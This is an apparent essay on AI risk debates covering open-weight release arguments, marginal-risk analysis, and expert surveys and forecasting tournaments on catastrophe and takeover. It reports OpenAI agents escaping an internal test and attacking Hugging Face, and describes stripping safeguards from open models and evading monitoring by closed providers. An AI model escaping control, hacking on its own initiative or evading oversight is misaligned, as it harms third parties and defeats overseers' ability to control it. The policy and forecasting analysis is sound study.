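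They also refuse to give a p(doom), since they consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer measures that would help whether or not the pessimists are right, which they group under resilience: better security, early warning, and many independent defences, so that one failure doesn't bring down everything else. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies because a mistake or break-in at any one of them could affect everybody.

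## Arguments for and against releasing model weights

One of the main arguments for publishing weights is that powerful AI shouldn't be left to a few companies, a concern Narayanan and Kapoor share. People can accept this argument without believing that AI is safe, and its best-known version starts from the premise that AI may become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat.

### Concentration of power

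Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, argued for releasing model weights in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing advanced models and ways to enforce them. He argued that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to deny people the model itself and allow them only a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT. But staff at the company that runs the service can still retrain the full model, study its insides and use it to build a better one, and so can anyone who steals it. Howard thought that if AI becomes extremely powerful, such groups could become more powerful than any state, and people who crave power would work their way into the companies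 and government departments that control access.

Howard preferred to give everyone the full model because he thought "most people are not Bad Guys" and would use it to create and protect. Under his proposal, the law would punish harmful uses and require anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. He also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim has looked weak since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Running a test is a kind of use, but a law about applications would be unlikely to cover it.

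Delangue made a similar argument to the UN Security Council by video on 23 September 2026. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). He meant that attackers can have stronger AI than defenders, and that a few companies and countries can have stronger AI than everybody else. He also asked for stronger rules on disclosing incidents, including a duty to share the full record of what an AI agent did. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Howard had written his essay against such proposals.

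Governments and AI companies can cut people off from frontier models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the US government and Anthropic each restricted what others could do with such models within two weeks of each other, and how businesses and governments responded by looking for AI that nobody else could switch off. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, first author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an evaluation of the risks and benefits of open release, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models.

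An obvious objection to publishing weights is that it spreads dangerous abilities as widely as useful ones. Even some people who publish weights raise it. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that a release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and very rich organisations all at once, and that the developer can't choose which of them get access. Less skilled users can also rely on the work of more skilled ones, because once a professional team strips out the safeguards and republishes the model, an ordinary user only has to download it.

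Howard is surely right that most people mean no harm, but this does little to settle whether releasing model weights is safe. Suppose that 20 million people use open models and that one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder. The danger from those 20 people depends on whether the other 19,999,980 can stop them or repair the damage. They often could if the attack were a computer virus, but they might not if it were a pandemic.

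Publishing weights may also spread power less widely than Howard hoped. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) expect open models to help companies compete in building applications, but to do little to reduce the dominance of a few firms in chips and computing. Publishing weights would also do little to address Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments. In his Anthropic post, he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that such a government trains in secret for its army and security services, and a government would not publish the weights of a secret model.

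### Scrutiny, patches and recalls

Supporters of open weights often appeal to the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from a group of companies that Microsoft published in July 2026, points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet. The companies expect AI to develop in the same way. They argue that if many researchers can examine a model, they will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders never detect.

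Part of this is clearly true, since much of the research into how networks work requires the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, so nobody can repeat experiments on them afterward, and that the safety filters on closed models rule out some research. One group wanted to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce.

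But weights are not much like source code. A programmer can read the faulty line in a program and rewrite it, whereas, as Soares objected, having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. Researchers therefore learn about a model mostly by experimenting on it. Open-weight developers also often keep their training data private, so outsiders can't trace the source of a bias or check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test.

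The comparison with open-source software also fails for repairs when a flaw helps the user hurt someone else, though it holds for flaws that hurt the user. When volunteers patch a flaw in Linux, an open-source operating system, users have good reason to install the patch because the flaw puts them at risk. The developer of a closed model can correct it for everybody at once. With an open model, as Tse and colleagues note, a correction works only if the people who hold copies choose to adopt it, and somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old version.

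A developer can release a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. This reason isn't decisive, because waiting also keeps the weights from people who would have put them to good use.

Safeguards inside the weights offer only limited protection after a release. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Developers can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model with harmless data. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to reactivate, but a user can still supply the missing material in a document. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review mentions a recent preprint that found no current method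 withstands every kind of tampering.

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about a single failure that affects everybody extends to the apps built on a model. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, points out that if thousands of apps run on one closed model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Tse and colleagues have the same concern about open models, since most applications may end up relying on a few popular ones. Openness reduces this risk if it leads developers to build on different models, but not by much if they all download the same one.

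Staged release is a compromise that keeps some of the benefits of outside scrutiny while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic nevertheless argued in a late September report that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

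### Defence and monitoring

The signatories of the July letter also argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Delangue told the Security Council that closed models had refused to help his team respond to the July attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the team used an open model. Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2024. Looking for security flaws is not in itself misuse, since software owners do it as well as attackers, and a closed service that can't tell them apart will turn away some defenders and help some attackers.

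Amodei doubts that broad access always favours defence, and his main example is biology. Software is unusually easy to defend in one respect, because once a patch is written, copying it costs almost nothing. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid vaccines. He thinks rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast factories would make a vaccine.

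Kapoor and colleagues had more reassuring evidence on biology. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not make the information needed for a biological attack significantly easier to find than the internet already did. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence about current ones. Their other point remains more relevant: information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack, and the best place to stop one may be at a later stage. Still, someone could believe that open models help defend against hackers and also help people carry out biological attacks. The letter's general claim about defence does not address this possibility.

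Monitoring gives closed models another advantage. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe writes that attackers who used closed models had to keep setting up fake accounts and talk the model into helping them, while the company logged what they did. If the company later caught them, defenders would learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe believes this risk helped keep many attackers from using AI agents. Then Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which attackers could run in private and, he thinks, easily retrain to accept any request.

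Saxe's evidence that logging had held attackers back is weak, since he mostly infers it from how little they seemed to be using agents. One reader, who thought DeepSeek's V4 models were already very powerful, was surprised that criminals had not used them more, perhaps because large models are difficult to run. If so, that difficulty also held attackers back, not just fear of the logs.

Saxe thinks restricting open models would come too late. He instead wants defenders to have the best AI available, including Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, even if attackers sometimes get access too. Under his proposal, defenders could have broad access without published weights, though the letter's signatories treat the two as much the same thing. A closed service available to every defender would strengthen them and still let the company running it monitor attackers. But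 the company would have to stop refusing people in the position of Delangue's team, and everyone's security would then depend on a service the company could withdraw.

### The gap between open and closed models

Nathan Lambert considers this dependence unacceptable for essential infrastructure and thinks critics exaggerate the danger of open models. His April 2026 Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, responds to people who feared that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would arrive before the world had secured its software. Lambert objects that they treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed. He expects the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, and he considers a delay of 6 to 18 months a blessing because it lets people see what is coming while a useful open ecosystem survives. He recalls that similar fears about GPT-2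 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 passed.

He also argues that weights alone are not enough to make a dangerous system, because an attacker would also need the software tools that let the model act and a great deal of computing power. Lambert's rough guess is that a model on the scale of Mythos has about 8 trillion weights, compared with about 1 trillion for the largest open models at the time. Running it would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He concludes that publishing such a model would give the best attackers better tools but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager".

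That cost would stop teenagers, but not a government or a successful ransomware gang. Saxe says that GLM-5.2 runs on just eight H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. At Lambert's rate of about $100 per chip per day, that would cost about $800 a day, or somewhat more because H200s are more expensive. Compressed versions will need less hardware. GLM-5.2 is less capable than Mythos, but many of the attacks that Saxe describes don't require a model as capable as Mythos. Lambert's point about cost also creates a problem for Howard, because if only well-funded organisations can run the strongest open models, publishing the weights shares power among companies and governments more than among ordinary people.

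The critics worry that open models will become skilled enough to find software flaws before defenders have repaired them, whether or not the gap between closed and open models stays fixed. If an open equivalent of Mythos takes twelve months to arrive instead of six, attackers still get the model, and the extra six months help only if defenders use them. Lambert names as one of his main uncertainties how much important software people could repair during months of private access, and what they will never fix.

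Lambert also comes closer to the critics' view on hacking. He expects open models to keep up better there than in medicine or law, because he suspects that most hacking ability comes from coding skill, which open developers can teach their models from public code. The UK government's estimate of a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities fits this. Lambert accepts that cyberattacks might be a "red line" above which publishing weights becomes "morally grey". He mainly objects to treating this danger as a case against open models in general.

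### Marginal risk

Many of these disagreements come from comparing a release with different alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues, with Narayanan among them, proposed a way to make the comparison explicit. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do without it, and they divide the analysis into six steps. One of their examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically. In February 2024 they analysed it as follows:

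1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws that they can exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already have free tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one mistake isn't fatal.
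4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model in this way. They also doubted that closed services could reliably spot such use.
5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Language models were already making fuzzers more thorough and helping analysts to understand malicious software. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
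6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and improved models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable risk. Open image models could run on a phone, and non-experts could easily use versions trained to depict a particular person. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, which in their view left the marginal risk unproven but did not show that the studies were wrong.

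The low rating for hacking depended heavily on the last step. Saxe in effect argues that that step's first assumption had failed by summer 2026, because attackers had gained GLM-5.2 while defenders were losing access to Mythos. Someone applying the same six steps today could reasonably reach a different answer.

The answer also depends on the baseline, even when everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws better than any tool attackers can get today. Attackers now manage 100 successful break-ins a month, and with the new model they would manage 150. Compared with today's tools, publishing the weights adds 50 break-ins a month, or 1,200 over two years. But if another company is going to publish an equally good model in three months, attackers will reach 150 break-ins a month then anyway, so the first company's release adds 50 a month for three months,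 or 150 in total. If the other model is due on the same day, the release adds nothing. In general, the added harm is d × t, where d is the extra harm per month and t is the number of months until attackers would have had an equivalent anyway.

Each baseline suits a different decision-maker. A company that can't influence its rivals has good reason to include the models they are about to publish in its baseline. A government that could hold back all the companies should compare with today's tools, because its decision determines whether attackers get such a model at all. But if three companies with equally good models each treat their rivals' releases as inevitable, each could find that its own release adds nothing. All three then publish, and the 1,200 extra break-ins happen even though none of their assessments counted them. Forecasts about rivals are also uncertain, and a company that wants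 to publish benefits from predicting that its rivals will too. Its release may even help rivals publish sooner, because they can learn from it.

Using today's tools as the baseline also has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues warn of this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

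Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing an open release with offering the same model as a closed service. The added risk then comes mostly from the developer losing the ability to monitor users and cut them off. That ability matters a lot if Saxe is right about how much attackers fear having their activity logged, but much less if closed services can't recognise attackers.

The framework has no step for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves out AI takeover, which Kapoor and colleagues mention only in a footnote and call speculative. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights worsens that risk compared with keeping a model closed. A reader could therefore accept every argument about marginal risk and still hold any view on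 whether AI will escape human control. If an open model turned out to be dangerously misaligned, nobody could recall the copies, but many more researchers would have had the chance to notice the problem while the model was still too weak to do much harm.

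## What surveys and forecasting studies found

Most of the people quoted so far volunteered their opinions. Surveys can show how common those opinions are among people who know the field. Forecasting studies can show whether people change their minds after hearing the other side at length, but neither method can measure the danger itself.

### Rating scales and open questions

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work in or study machine learning, out of 1,090 invited by email. Most of the invitations went to people who had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table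 shows eight of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
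| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

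Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

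The professions differed little on whether such drives will emerge, but a great deal on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. They also differed on whether today's methods could produce AGI, which academics and people in industry mostly doubted, as LeCun does. That doubt is a reason not to worry yet, but it is unrelated to whether AGI would be controllable.

The column for safety researchers probably describes only seven people, though. Field puts them at 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten out of 111. But the percentages for the four occupational groups fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, and every average in the column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.86 is 13/7). Most of Field's safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also supported the survey, so they can't represent alignment researchers in general.

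The figures for the whole sample are more reliable. They show that 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100 = 20), so the sample doesn't divide neatly into worriers and sceptics.

A much larger survey seems to contradict Field's. University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by topic, mostly by hand, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Karanam counted alignment and control (4.0%) separately from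 existential risk, although many alignment researchers would call them the same worry. An answer could count under several topics, so the two together make up at most 7.4%. Concentration of power, Delangue's main concern, came up in 3.9% of the answers, and 5.1% complained about hype.

Both results can be right, because an open question about the biggest worry mainly shows what is already on people's minds. Parents asked what worries them most about school may well say bullying, but they would still agree that schools should prepare for fires. Similarly, a researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the 2080s may worry more about fraud this year. Karanam's subtitle, which says the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about the existential threat, therefore overstates the result. A rating scale has the opposite weakness, because it brings up the risk for people and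 they give up nothing by agreeing. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could easily agree that researchers should be concerned about it.

Neither survey collected probability estimates. Field cites one that did, by the research group AI Impacts. Roughly 40% of the thousands of NeurIPS authors in that survey gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, so alignment researchers are not the only ones who give double-digit estimates.

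Even the probabilities people give depend on how they understand the question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably say 1/6, while someone asked whether a star could come up might think of 4/6. Two people with the same evidence about AI could differ in the same way if one counts only the danger the evidence supports and the other counts all the danger it doesn't rule out.

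### An expert panel in 2026

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers answers from May and June 2026. The institute is questioning a panel of AI experts repeatedly over three years. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics.

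The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. That threshold is over 800 million people today, which is far short of extinction. The experts gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

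| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The table shows the experts' median answers. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and thought the rapid scenario 30% likely and the slow one 70% likely would put the overall risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Two people who accepted every figure in the table could still disagree fivefold about the risk this century if one was sure that progress would be slow and the other was sure it would be rapid.

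The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%, so the groups with more expertise were more worried on this question. In the rapid scenario, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That is well above the 5% chance they gave a mass-death catastrophe by 2050, and it gives some support to Amodei's and Delangue's concern about who will hold power.

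The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous nine months both groups had raised their forecasts of AI's impact in 2040. Field's finding that 42% thought AGI too far away to worry about may therefore already be out of date. The panel's own figures also call for some care. The institute had to correct its first report on the panel, which had misdescribed a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

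None of these surveys reports the views of open-source practitioners as a group. Field divided respondents into academics, industry, safety researchers and others, Karanam compared academia with industry, and the institute's panel consists of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some respondents have surely published model weights, but they can't be identified. The near-zero estimates from people such as Delangue are personal statements, and these surveys can't show whether most people who build open models agree with him or with danielms, who wants frontier development stopped.

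### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. The people who knew least about alignment concepts were the least worried. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

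This doesn't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about alignment, which would produce the same pattern. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms from their job and probably took the job because they were worried. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the premise about gaining power, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

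Field's abstract also overstates the experts' ignorance. It puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. According to a table in the same paper, 63% had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Field ran a small experiment on this. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The 87 of 111 respondents who reached this part became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings raised concern about as much as the news article did. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and the Forecasting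 Research Institute has run two much longer ones.

### Four months of argument, then eight weeks

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group's estimates changed much over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

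One critic, Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, perhaps including "experts" who only built robot arms, and that they had too many other questions to deal with. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

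They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them specialists, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

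The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics began by reading a long series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

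The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The sceptics' highest final estimate was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

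Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement. After the project, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them, and summarizing an argument well may not require understanding it fully. But after 80 hours, it seems unlikely that the sceptics disagreed only because nobody had explained ideas like instrumental convergence to them.

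The strict definition of catastrophe explains only a small part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%. One reader of the study objected that even this broader definition leaves out many catastrophes, because an AI could permanently take control of the world and leave many people alive. The reader estimated that the strict definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from an AI takeover.

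Ending without agreement is also normal for such projects. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who took part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising ones. A good crux has to shift estimates a lot and have a real chance of going either way, and questions that met both conditions turned out to be hard to find.

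Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that shows why. Somebody puts the risk at 25% and considers a piece of good news that has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrives, their estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

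The good news would cut the estimate by three quarters, but it probably won't come, and its absence changes little. To measure how useful such a question is, one can compare it with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The uncertainty in an estimate p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when somebody is certain. For 25% it is 0.81 bits. Once the person knows whether the good news has arrived, the uncertainty left is on average 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.77 bits. The question has removed about 5% of the uncertainty, where the oracle would have removed all of it. For the median concerned participant, the best question in the whole study was about this good. For the median sceptic, the best one removed nearly 10%, but of a much smaller uncertainty.

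The sceptics' low estimates also limit how likely they can think it is that they will later raise them substantially. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently allow at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. A 20% chance would mean that today's estimate should already be at least 0.2%.

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%.

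Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of forecasters, under the aliases Yael (concerned, 22.9%) and Blake (sceptical, 0.2%). If testers find these abilities, Yael's forecast rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, so the gap grows from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3. If they don't, Yael's forecast falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2. The pair's combined forecasts give the discovery about a 22% chance, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

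So the camps' estimates would converge mostly if years passed without anything alarming happening. Alarming evidence would change some sceptics' estimates more than Blake's. The median sceptic expected to go from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The ratio between these estimates would fall from 250 to 25, but the difference would hardly change, so whether this counts as convergence depends on which measure one uses.

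This question is open until the end of 2030, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not settle it, because a "yes" also requires testers to conclude that models can copy themselves and evade deactivation. It isn't clear what would count as evading deactivation. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary on LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would be enough for surviving copies of an AI to restart the ones people had switched off, or whether the AI would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers.

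Another question, which may already have been answered, was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million to develop after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the answer depends on whether stopping them counts as disabling the AI or only as ending a test. Even a clear "yes" would not have reconciled the camps as they stood in 2023, when the median concerned participant expected it to lead to an estimate of 30% and the median sceptic to one of 0.2%.

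Another question was whether AI would solve open problems in mathematics, which it has since done. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), and neither group expected it to affect their view of the risk much. Several other often-debated questions made no difference at all to the median member of either group: whether AI would write popular apps, whether American economic growth would reach 4% a year, and whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed.

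Most participants thought very fast economic growth would affect their view of the risk, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower it. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, because it would take very powerful AI to produce it. Eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, because it would show that people controlled AI well enough to profit from it. The other four thought it would make no difference. Advocates on both sides spend a lot of effort predicting how fast AI will transform the economy, but this split suggests that a correct prediction would settle less than they hope.

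### The same danger in different centuries

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%, but the groups disagreed about when it would happen.

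| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is a median, and medians don't have to add up.)

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. But they expected the remaining tasks to take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and they thought an AI would need capable robots before it could take control of much in the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450, and three of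 the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

The agreement on 30–40% deserves limited weight because nobody has a track record of forecasting the 2600s, and several participants said even their estimates for 2100 were very rough. The timing also affects what to do now. If the danger lies mostly after 2200, humanity has time to learn from many generations of weaker AI, an opportunity Soares thinks it won't get.

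The two groups' estimates for 2100 differed most on the chance of AI deliberately wiping out humanity. The concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600 to 1. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17 to 1. For misuse that leaves people alive but causes a large drop in well-being, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. Doubting that AI will go rogue therefore does not imply a lack of concern about misuse, which is the basis for most of the case against publishing weights.

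Many of the sceptics still saw themselves as concerned about the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Starting points, long arguments and trust

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two camps disagree, despite understanding each other and expecting similar technology, because they start from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that killing every human would be extremely hard. The concerned group compared AI to a more capable species, and pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

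These starting points determine who has to prove what. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 70% chance and independent of the others. The probability that all ten happen is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Humanity therefore has about a 97% chance of surviving if extinction requires all ten steps, but only about a 3% chance if survival requires them. The difference comes entirely from which outcome is assumed to need the long list of conditions. Both figures are too extreme, because in reality the steps would influence one another.

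The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were usually wrong about the future. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader doubted that this was a general difference in outlook, and suggested that the concerned group might trust such arguments only when they are about AI, making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another reader thought the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has.

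A superforecaster who had worked on the earlier tournament agreed with the first reader. The superforecaster argued that if a long argument fails to sway intelligent people with good records and no obvious bias, that is a bad sign for the argument, though it doesn't mean their 0.1% estimate is right. This seems fair, but a participant in the study replied that the institute had picked these people because they were sceptical, and that their good records were on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. Several participants who were concerned about AI risk had equally good records.

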